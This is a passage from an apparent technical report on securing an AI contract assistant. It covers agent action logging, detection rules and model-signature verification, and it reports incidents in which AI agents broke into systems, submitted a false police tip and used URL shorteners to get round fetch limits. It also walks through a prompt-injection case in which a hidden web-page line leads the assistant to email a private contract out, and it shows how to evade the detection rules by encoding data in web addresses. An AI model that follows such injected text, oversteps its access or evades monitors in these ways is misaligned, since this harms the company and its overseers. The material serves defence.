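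Attackers have also tried to provoke such refusals. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hackers put a fake request about nuclear weapons inside a malicious script to try to manipulate the safety filters of AI tools analysing it.

OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks on its Astra model, which can find and exploit unknown flaws without human guidance, would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. It expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wants. In response, it is giving defenders wider access through the Daybreak Blue program, starting with a small group of testers. The trade-off seems sensible for a model with those abilities, but the program won't help a company that hasn't applied before a break-in.

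The invented company has more freedom because it controls both its model and its detectors. It could allow a flagged request from its security staff and alert a second person, but block the same request from an account in the sales department. It could also keep a second model ready for investigations, on a machine without access to e-mail or the company's contracts, and test beforehand that it will examine a malicious file.

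## Monitoring agents through their actions and logs

The hidden line on the supplier's web page might get past every classifier and probe the company runs, but it does little harm until the assistant sends the contract somewhere. The assistant needs a tool to do that, and the software that runs the tool can log each use. These logs stay useful when the company changes models, whereas an activation probe may need retraining. A customer who rents a model and never sees its activations can also keep these logs.

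### What the company can observe

Several programs at the invented company each record part of what the assistant does. The serving software records tool calls and their arguments. The document store records which files the assistant opened, and the login system records which credentials it used and from which machine. The firewall records which outside addresses it contacted and how much data went each way. The request gateway records which accounts sent requests and when.

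These records overlap, which helps when one of them is incomplete. If an agent uses one tool call to run a script that opens 500 files, the serving software records one call, but the document store records 500 reads. Logs of web addresses can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. A log of the addresses Claude requested would show only the shortening service, so engineers would need the network's record to learn which site the connection reached.

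### One task as a log

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents. It records each operation from start to finish as a span, and the spans from one task form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the span for a model call after the operation and the model. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing such records, lists similar naming patterns for agent runs and tool calls.

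Suppose the employee asks whether the supplier's delivery terms match the contract, and the hidden line works. The trace might look like this:

| Time | Span name | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02.0 | `invoke_agent contract_assistant` | Conversation c-4821, employee 317 |
| 10:14:02.1 | `chat company-model` | Model requests a web page |
| 10:14:03.0 | `execute_tool open_web_page` | supplier.example, 18 KB received |
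| 10:14:04.1 | `chat company-model` | Model requests the contract |
| 10:14:05.2 | `execute_tool search_documents` | Supplier contract, 210 KB read |
| 10:14:05.9 | `chat company-model` | Model requests an e-mail |
| 10:14:07.8 | `execute_tool send_email` | Recipient at mail.example, 210 KB attached |

Each row would be unremarkable by itself. The order matters here because the assistant received text from outside, read a private document, and then sent a message the employee had not asked for.

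Each span also has named fields. The last one could contain these:

```
gen_ai.operation.name      execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name           send_email
gen_ai.conversation.id     c-4821
company.recipient_domain   mail.example
company.bytes_sent         210000
```

The names beginning with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry, and the company's engineers added the other two.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives their status as "Development" and advises against switching versions by default in software that follows version 1.36 or earlier. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of a tool span's name. Two programs at the same company can therefore record the same event under different names. A detection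 rule written for the new name would miss events recorded under the old one without producing an error, so engineers should send a harmless test event through each rule after every software update.

### Two rules for the same task

A fixed rule describes something the company has decided in advance to stop:

```
WHEN  gen_ai.tool.name = "send_email"
AND   company.recipient_domain is not on the approved list
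AND   an earlier span with the same gen_ai.conversation.id
      opened an outside web page
THEN  hold the e-mail until the employee approves it
```

This rule stops the e-mail in the example even if nobody recognizes the hidden line. It compares conversations rather than traces because an employee's follow-up question starts a new trace, while the web page's text stays in the conversation. Axiom, another seller of logging software, lists the conversation identifier as a field to include "when available", so the engineers have to check that their software records it.

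An attacker who guesses the rule can avoid it. The hidden line could tell the assistant to open a web address with the contract's text inside it, and the attacker would then read the text from the log of their own web server. A rule based on a learned baseline could catch this:

```
WHEN  gen_ai.tool.name = "open_web_page"
AND   the web address is longer than 99.99% of those
      opened in the past 30 days
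THEN  alert the security staff
```

If the assistant opens 40,000 pages a day and staff keep using it in the same way, this rule raises about four alerts a day. Its threshold is based on 1.2 million examples rather than a guess about how long a suspicious address would be. But an attacker who wants only the contract's price can fit it into one short address, which neither rule would flag. To prevent this, the company would have to limit which sites the assistant can open.

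The fixed rule also acts before harm occurs. Anthropic has built a similar safeguard for its own tests, using a classifier instead of a written rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

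### Sorting alerts with a language model

A company with dozens of rules gets more alerts than its staff can read, and most alerts about rare attacks are false. Language models now do some of the sorting. Typically, software first groups alerts that share an account, machine, credential or conversation within a short period. A language model then reads each group with the surrounding log entries and some background on the account, and assigns the group a severity score with a short explanation. Staff review the groups with the highest scores first.

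Grouping alerts accounts for much of the reduction in false alerts. Suppose 1% of harmless requests involve a website nobody at the company has visited before, 1% involve a folder the employee may not open, and 1% come from a new machine. Each rule alone would raise 1,000 false alerts a day. If the three were unrelated, only one harmless request in a million would trigger them all, or about one every ten days. In practice they are related, because a new employee could easily trigger all three on the first morning. A language model with access to the account's age may rank that group lower, whereas a simple count of alerts would not.

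The model that sorts the alerts reads text that an attacker may have written. For example, the hidden line on the supplier's page could also claim that the e-mail is part of an authorized security test. The company should therefore let this model rank alerts but not delete them, and give it no tools. The company should also send alerts from the most important fixed rules straight to a person, and have somebody read a random sample of the low-ranked groups.

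Anthropic used the same two-step approach on a much larger scale to search its old records, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first step checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the first step selected. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

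An earlier search missed one of the four incidents because it did not cover the right transcripts, a gap that better sorting could not have fixed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Its method for finding such tests overlooked some, which staff came across only in August while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

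### How Hugging Face noticed its intruder

An AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. Hugging Face was already using a language model to separate security alerts from daily noise, and it reports that the correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion.

The agent was fairly conspicuous. Fortune (2026) reports that most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed, and failed attempts are easy to count. The security company Elastic argues that its existing rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour involved. That may be true, but Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the intrusion after Hugging Face had described it, so the comparison doesn't show how soon a busy team would have picked out the right alerts. A list of suspicious addresses would probably have helped less, because the agent received its instructions through ordinary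 public web services, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains.

The intruder moved between Hugging Face's server clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people as well as software had been slow to respond.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agent had done. At one minute per action, a person would need almost 300 hours to read the log. Hugging Face gave the log to analysis agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect.

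Commercial models had refused to help because the analysis meant submitting real attack commands and hostile code, and the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Switching to GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines also meant that the log, which referred to stolen credentials, did not have to leave the company. The invented company would have the same reason to analyse its logs in-house, even if a commercial provider were willing to help.

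Investigators reconstructed the agent's actions from its own logs on a code sandbox, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline counts only the actions they could recover, and a more careful intruder might have deleted the logs.

### How long detection took

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within a week of the agent's first recorded action on 9 July. OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out, took longer to understand what had happened. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack Hugging Face had just disclosed affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied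 that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It e-mailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

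Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and submitting the tip involved no break-in. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

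| Incident | First known action | Who noticed, and when | Time to detection | Affected organization told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Up to 7 days | Found it itself |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | After 83 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, by 7 October | Up to 81 days | After 81 days |
| Test of an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | 6–8 months | By 9 September |

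The table can't be used to rank the companies, because the incidents differ in severity and the companies chose what to search for. Hugging Face caught its intruder through live monitoring, while OpenAI found the Medicare breach and Anthropic found the January incident by going back through old records. Services Australia's staff saw OpenAI's e-mail about 84 days after the breach. Checking the inbox faster would have shortened that delay by only a day and a half, while reviewing the agent's actions on the day of the breach could have shortened it by weeks.

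A quick response can also come after a long delay in detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. An earlier Anthropic risk report had not covered the platforms those contractors used.

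Anthropic's real-time classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, since that agent was supposed to visit websites and did not have to escape from anything. A fixed rule that holds any form an agent tries to submit to an outside site could have stopped it. Such a rule would make the agent much less useful for testing web tasks, though the testers could run those tasks on copies of websites.

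### Patterns across many accounts

Operators can detect some misuse only by looking at many accounts together. One example is copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

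Anthropic described looking for coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and matching patterns of requests. It also looked for prompts useful as training material, such as requests for the model's step-by-step reasoning. Neither sign is conclusive alone, because employees of one customer may share a payment card and a teacher may want the reasoning too. An innocent explanation is much less likely when thousands of linked accounts all ask for reasoning on a schedule. Those copying the model can respond by mixing in unrelated traffic, and Anthropic reported that one network of more than 20,000 accounts did so.

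The invented company could use the same approach against stolen passwords, although it doesn't need to protect an open-weight model from copying. If it only flags accounts that open more than 50 contracts in a day, a thief with 40 passwords could stay below the limit by opening ten contracts through each account. If the company also counts by the machine that sent the requests, it finds one machine opening 400. Counting by network address would work less well, because everyone in the office may share one.

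### Privacy, tired staff and logs within reach

Logs detailed enough to explain an attack also contain the questions staff asked. An employee who asked whether two medicines were safe together probably hasn't thought about who can read the question later. The company could keep tool names, file names, destinations and data volumes for all staff, but store the text separately and open it only to investigate an alert. OpenTelemetry's conventions make this easier because, according to Greptime, engineers can record message content in a separate event instead of on the span.

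Deleting the logs after 30 days would protect staff, but with that limit OpenAI could not have found the Medicare breach 54 days later, and Anthropic could not have found the January incident in August. Keeping the action records for a year and the text for a month seems a reasonable compromise for the invented company. However, an investigator who arrived in the third month would see that the assistant had sent a contract but could not read the instruction that caused it.

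More monitoring also means more interruptions. If a rule wakes an engineer three nights in a row for nothing, the engineer will be tempted to mute it. The company could let only a few fixed rules call somebody at night, such as one that detects a contract being sent to an unapproved address, and leave alerts about unusually long web addresses for the morning. It should review how often each rule's alerts were correct, and rewrite or remove the rules whose alerts almost never are.

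An agent that can change its own log can erase the record of what it did, either on an attacker's instructions or by accident while cleaning up files. The program that carries out the tool calls should therefore write the log and immediately send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Each entry can also contain the hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain unless they recalculate every later hash. A copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal the recalculation.

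Read access to logs is also a risk. The contract assistant cannot edit anything, but it can search the company's documents. If the engineers save its logs in a folder that the search tool covers, an employee could ask the assistant what colleagues have asked it, and an attacker could use a hidden line to ask which rules have raised alerts.

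## What a signature on a model proves

Hashes and signatures can establish whether the model behind the assistant was the one the company approved, which logs of the assistant's actions don't show. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account vouched for an exact set of files, but not that the holder was honest or careful.

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for signing models, along with a free tool that uses it.

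### Signing a folder

Suppose the invented company finds a safetensors version of its document sorter, and the sorter's developer wants to sign it. The folder contains four files. The signing tool works as follows:

1. It hashes each file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives 64 hexadecimal digits whether the file is a kilobyte or 140 gigabytes long.
2. It writes the manifest (with the hashes shortened here):

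```
chat_template.jinja    52e9…
config.json            3b1f…
model.safetensors      c4d8…
tokenizer.json         a07c…
```

3. It puts the manifest into a signed statement in a standard format called in-toto, in which each file is a "subject" with its hash.
4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in an envelope, so that nobody has to keep track of two files.
5. It adds what a checker will need, such as a public key or certificate, and saves everything as one small file, `model.sig`.

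The developer uploads `model.sig` beside the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method works for any file format because it doesn't change the model's files.

The developer could instead sign each file separately, but an attacker could then combine a signed template from one model with signed weights from another. A single hash over the whole folder would prevent that, but anyone checking it would need every file. CoSAI points out that a manifest of separate hashes lets a computer hash several files at once. It also lets a company check only the files it uses, which helps when a repository holds the same model in both safetensors and pickle formats.

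To verify the folder, the company's server checks that the company accepts the signer, then checks the signature and the hashes as described in the opening section. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model. Verification succeeds on the signed folder and fails after someone deletes `config.json`, even though the weights are unchanged.

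That strictness is useful because a signature over the weights alone would not have detected the November attack by an AI agent, described earlier, in which the configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python code. The server should also refuse a folder containing files that the manifest doesn't list, because adding a Python file leaves all the listed hashes correct.

### Stored keys and keyless signing

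The simplest way to sign a model is with a private key that the developer keeps for years. A server needs only the matching public key to check the signature, so it can do this without an internet connection. But anyone who steals the private key can sign as the developer until somebody notices the theft.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers an alternative called keyless signing. It does use a key, but only briefly:

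1. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys.
2. The developer logs in through an existing account, for example at GitHub, and the account provider issues a token confirming who logged in. An automated training job can use an identity of its own.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate expires soon afterwards.
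4. The tool signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. It records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and adds proof of the entry to `model.sig`.

The company can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

Rekor's proof that an entry is in the log is short even when the log is enormous. Rekor hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single top hash. The proof consists of the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion entries. Anyone can combine these with the entry's own hash and check that the result matches the published top hash.

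The log also makes secret signing difficult. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model under the company's name. The insider can still sign the model, but the signature leaves a public entry in the log. This helps only if someone at the company watches the log for unexpected entries.

Keyless signing replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen login. A thief with a developer's login token can get a certificate in the developer's name, though it normally expires soon. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in Sigstore that let a single stolen token give permanent signing access. Chainguard found the flaw and explains how to fix it. Short-lived certificates still seem safer than a key that sits on a laptop for five years, but they depend on more software working correctly.

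The choice also depends on whether the server has internet access. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) notes that offline servers need stored keys or certificates, because keyless verification has to reach Sigstore's public services. A company can also run a private copy of Sigstore, which keeps its employees' names and release dates out of a public log.

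### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI divides signed claims into three kinds. An integrity claim covers a model's exact contents, a provenance claim covers how it was made, and a property claim covers anything else about it, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the qualification "as attested by identity A".

| Kind of claim | Example | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | These four files have these hashes | Whether the files are safe, or whether someone altered them before signing |
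| Provenance | We made this model by training model B on dataset D | Whether the account is true and complete, or whether D contains poisoned examples |
| Stated property | This model resisted all 300 attacks in test T | How it responds to anything outside T |

An integrity claim can't reveal changes that an insider at the developer made before signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the hashes in the two signed statements differ, someone changed the files in between, perhaps legitimately.

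A provenance claim could be false, and a customer has little chance of checking it by repeating the training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that training involves random steps and depends on the hardware, so a second run may not reproduce the same weights. Even a true claim may give false reassurance, because a developer could truthfully name a dataset of billions of documents without knowing that 250 of them create a backdoor.

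Signed test results have the same limits as unsigned ones, but a signature stops the developer from later denying that it reported them, and stops a reseller from changing 12 failures to none.

CoSAI tries to make false claims riskier and harder to make. Customers decide which identities to trust, and can stop trusting one that turns out to have lied. Different parties can also sign different claims about the same model. If the developer signs the files and an independent laboratory signs the test results, an attacker has to compromise both to fake both. Neither measure protects the first customer who relies on a false claim, but an investigator can later use the claims to find every model built from the same bad data.

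Most of this is still planned. The 2025 OMS format covers integrity and reserves a section for other details that the tool did not yet support. CoSAI defines three levels of maturity. The first is a plain signature, the second is a signature that links a model to its ancestors, and the third is a set of statements that a server can check automatically against a company's rules.

### Whose signature is it?

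Anyone with an e-mail account can make a valid signature. Mir2k, the account behind two of the poisoned GGUF models on Hugging Face, could have signed both in a few minutes. A tool that reported only "signature valid" would have approved them.

The OMS tool therefore makes the user specify the expected signer. For a keyless signature, the user gives an identity, such as an e-mail address, and the provider that confirmed it. The company has to get these details from somewhere other than the model's page, ideally the developer's website or a contract, because an attacker who controls the page can change the name on it.

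A model's signature file can include the public key needed to check the signature. If the server uses that key without verifying it, an attacker can replace the model, sign the replacement with a new key and put the matching public key in the file. The signature check would then pass. To prevent this, the server must compare the key in the file with one the company obtained separately.

A valid signature from the expected signer doesn't prove that the server has received the intended model. A large developer signs dozens of models under one name, and Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute another of the developer's models or an older release of the same one. The server's policy should therefore specify the model's name and version as well as the signer. It can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as CoSAI's example of refusing all pickle files.

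The invented company can easily simplify this by having its engineers sign the approved folder themselves after they scan the model, read the template and run their test attacks. The server then needs to accept only one identity, the company's own release account. This also covers the volunteer's GGUF file, which has no signature from the original developer. The signature records that the engineers approved these exact files, so it is only as reliable as their checks.

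### Checking just before loading

A check at download can't detect changes made while the file is on the company's disk, so CoSAI recommends a second check just before the software loads the model.

An attacker can still swap a file after it has been checked if the program reads it once to hash it and then opens it again to load it, much as with the timing flaw in Diffusers. Spoczynski and Melara point out this kind of gap, but their own sample code for PyTorch also reopens the file after hashing it. It is safer for a program to hash the same bytes it then loads.

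Kliukovkin describes another gap in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. A helper program can download and verify the model before the model server starts. If only the model server crashes and restarts, the helper doesn't run again, so the server loads files that nobody has rechecked. Another program sharing the storage could have changed them. Giving the model server read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the other program may still have permission to write.

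Most AI servers also copy the weights from ordinary memory to the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), which does the model's arithmetic. An attacker who can write to GPU memory could alter the weights there even after a perfect check on the main processor. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to hash the weights once they are in GPU memory, which detects changes made during loading. Changes made later, while the model is running, would require a different defence, such as hardware attestation.

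### How long hashing takes

Hashing has to read every byte, so the time is roughly the model's size divided by the speed of the slowest part. Take a 140 GB model, about the size of 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, on a disk that reads 131 MB a second:

140,000 MB ÷ 131 MB per second ≈ 1,070 seconds, or about 18 minutes

Kliukovkin measured the cost on a cloud machine whose disk had that speed:

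| Model size | Download without hashing | Hashing during download | Hashing after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220 s | 2,220 s | 3,407 s |

Hashing the larger model afterwards added nearly 20 minutes, close to the estimate. The smaller model fitted in the machine's 32 GB of memory, so the second pass could avoid the disk and added only 13 seconds. At that rate, about 1 GB a second, 140 GB would take a little over two minutes. Most of the 20 minutes was evidently spent reading from the slow disk, not hashing.

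Hashing during the download added almost no time because the processor could hash each piece before the next one arrived. In Kliukovkin's set-up, the server downloads the model each time it starts, so this check also comes shortly before loading. The invented company keeps its file on disk, so it should hash the file as it loads. At 1 GB a second, hashing its GGUF file of just over 4 GB would take about four seconds, and no one would notice the delay. These figures leave out checking the signature itself, which takes the same time regardless of the model's size. Keyless checks may also need a few exchanges with Sigstore's servers, and Kliukovkin did not measure how long those take.

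Sentry makes hashing faster by dividing the work among thousands of GPU threads. Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, with each step using the result of the previous one. Sentry instead cuts the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them at the same time, and combines the hashes in pairs, as Rekor does with its log entries.

The largest model in Gan and Ghodsi's tests was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry's best version was between 11 and 269 times as fast, with the smallest gains for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Signing took about 9 milliseconds. For GPT2-XL, Sentry's best version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory, while a simpler one that first copied the weights into a single block needed an extra 8.6 GB.

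Sentry would be most useful to someone who loads large models often or sends them straight from storage to the GPU. It would save the invented company a few seconds. Sentry hashes the weights in memory rather than the files on disk, so the company would still need an ordinary check for the chat template and settings. The signer also has to use Sentry's method, because hashing in pairs gives a different result from hashing the file in one pass.

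Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose a similar system for models above 100 GB. They write that checking such a model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU, but they report no benchmarks, and their figures are hard to reconcile. They estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. They claim that a GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but moving 100 GB of weights onto the GPU over the 32 GB/s connection they describe would take at least three seconds. GPU hashing probably is much faster for large models, as Sentry's results suggest, but nobody seems to have published a measurement at that size.

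### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to CoSAI, this made NGC the first major model hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale.

Hugging Face matters more because it hosts millions of models from strangers. Sigstore proposed that hubs like Hugging Face and Kaggle check signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page. In April 2025, Red Hat described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility, and it seems nobody has publicly announced it since. Developers can still upload `model.sig` there like any other file, but users have to find it and check it themselves.

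Signing is useful only if servers check the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking them every time someone uses a model, including as the starting point for another model. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcement where servers download models "remains manual", meaning an engineer has to add the check.

Kubernetes runs programs from packages called container images, and existing tools can refuse an image that lacks an approved signature. But KServe, a common system for serving models on Kubernetes, usually downloads the model separately after the signature check, so those tools don't examine the model's bytes.

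Red Hat distributes a tool that adds a model check to any program an engineer has labelled for it. It works on files that are already in place and doesn't know KServe's settings for where models come from. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's own downloader, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the idea when the paper appeared. (Kliukovkin therefore has an interest in showing that existing tools fall short, although the description of how KServe downloads models is easy to confirm.)

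Operators can also package the model as a container image, so that Kubernetes handles it like any other program. KServe now supports this, partly through Kliukovkin's work. Operators may adopt it for speed and get better security as a side effect. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 12 seconds when the server had already stored the image. Downloading the files again took 41 minutes. But the first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download. The tools that check signatures also still need special configuration to find a model packaged this way.

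Any of these checks has to fail closed, meaning that the server refuses to load a model it can't verify. An attacker who can replace a model can usually delete its signature too, so a server that accepts unsigned models has no protection. Kliukovkin's proposal includes a mode that only warns, meant for a limited period while a company signs its existing models. In the strict mode, an attacker with access to the storage can stop the server from starting, but the invented company could manage without its assistant for a morning more easily than it could recover from a stolen contract.

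The company doesn't use Kubernetes, so it can write a short start-up script that verifies the model folder and starts the server only if the check succeeds.

### If someone can forge signatures

A signature is useful only while nobody can forge one without the private key. In December 2026, people had new reasons to doubt that some widely used signature schemes met this condition.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical, so patching a single program would not fix them.

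The joint statement doesn't name an algorithm or specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, or what an attack would cost. It therefore gives no evidence that anyone can forge a signature on a model, but it doesn't rule this out. Anthropic and OpenAI say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They have also moved up the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they consider the problem serious.

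Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are at risk. The NSA wants operators to look out for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and for a group of signature schemes that includes Ed25519, but it did not list RSA, an older scheme. From this, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This would matter a great deal for models, because Sigstore commonly signs with one of those curves, P-256.

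Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a weaker conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing and gave broader advice than Valsorda. He told readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Hurst is right that the public wording isn't enough to settle the question, but Valsorda's reading seems a sensible basis for planning, since preparing for it takes little effort.

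If an attacker could forge the developer's signature, they could add a hidden instruction to the chat template, write a new manifest with the new hash and sign it in the developer's name, and the server's check would succeed. The hashes would still work, since neither Valsorda nor Hurst reports any sign of trouble with hash functions. The company can therefore record the hash of its approved manifest in the server's own settings and require an exact match, which a forged signature wouldn't bypass. But the company still has to rely on the signature the first time it downloads a new version, because it has no earlier hash to compare.

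The long-term solution is a post-quantum signature scheme. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend moving to ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for such signatures. Where that isn't yet possible, Valsorda suggests P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys in the meantime. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, wrote in October that products already included post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys but that signatures lagged behind.

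In *Minisign 2 is here*, Denis (2026), who wrote a popular tool for signing files, finds no direct replacement for Ed25519, because most post-quantum schemes are slow or have large keys or signatures. These drawbacks should trouble model developers less than most people. A few extra kilobytes make no difference beside a file of several gigabytes, and the server checks the signature only when it loads the model.

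New schemes can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours on a reduced version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can confirm the result by watching it recover keys and sign chosen messages. Nobody outside the organizations involved can test the December findings this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods.

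Hurst warns that a computer given a new scheme's key remains exposed for as long as it trusts the old one, because an attacker can still forge the old key's signatures. When the invented company moves to a new scheme, it has to sign its approved models again and then remove the old key from every server. If it uses keyless signing, it also has to wait for Sigstore to change, because Fulcio's certificates and Rekor's log depend on signatures of their own.

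## Verifying compressed and modified versions of a signed model

The developer's signature covers the full-precision weights, but the invented company runs a four-bit GGUF file that a volunteer made from them.

The volunteer could sign the GGUF file too, which would show who made it. But a volunteer who planted a backdoor during quantization could also sign the result. The engineers need to know whether the copy is faithful, meaning exactly what honest quantization of the developer's weights would produce.

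The most direct way to check whether a quantized model came from the signed original is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Programmers already check ordinary software this way. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite tests in which rebuilding gave identical bytes for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. They then investigate whether the same check works for quantized models.

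### Why honest copies can differ

Quantizing the same weights twice doesn't always give the same file, because the result depends on the recipe, which sets how many bits each tensor gets. Q4_K_M, the label on a popular kind of four-bit GGUF file, refers to a standard recipe, but the person making the file can change that recipe for particular tensors.

The quantized model can also depend on calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model runs on sample text. The quantizer uses this data to round the most important weights more carefully. llama.cpp stores it in a file called an importance matrix.

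Finally, the result depends on how the compiler translated the quantizing program into machine instructions. The program tries several step sizes for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. This involves many multiplications followed by additions. Some processors can do both in one instruction and round once, while others round after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. When two step sizes are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the program picks and therefore which numbers it stores.

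### What 198 popular repositories record

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild one of its files bit for bit, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them.

The zero partly reflects the file format. GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the repositories' descriptions. Of these, 19 named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or rounding setting. The 148 is somewhat generous because a fine-tuned model could qualify with its parent's weights. Only 111 repositories included a full-precision GGUF of their own.

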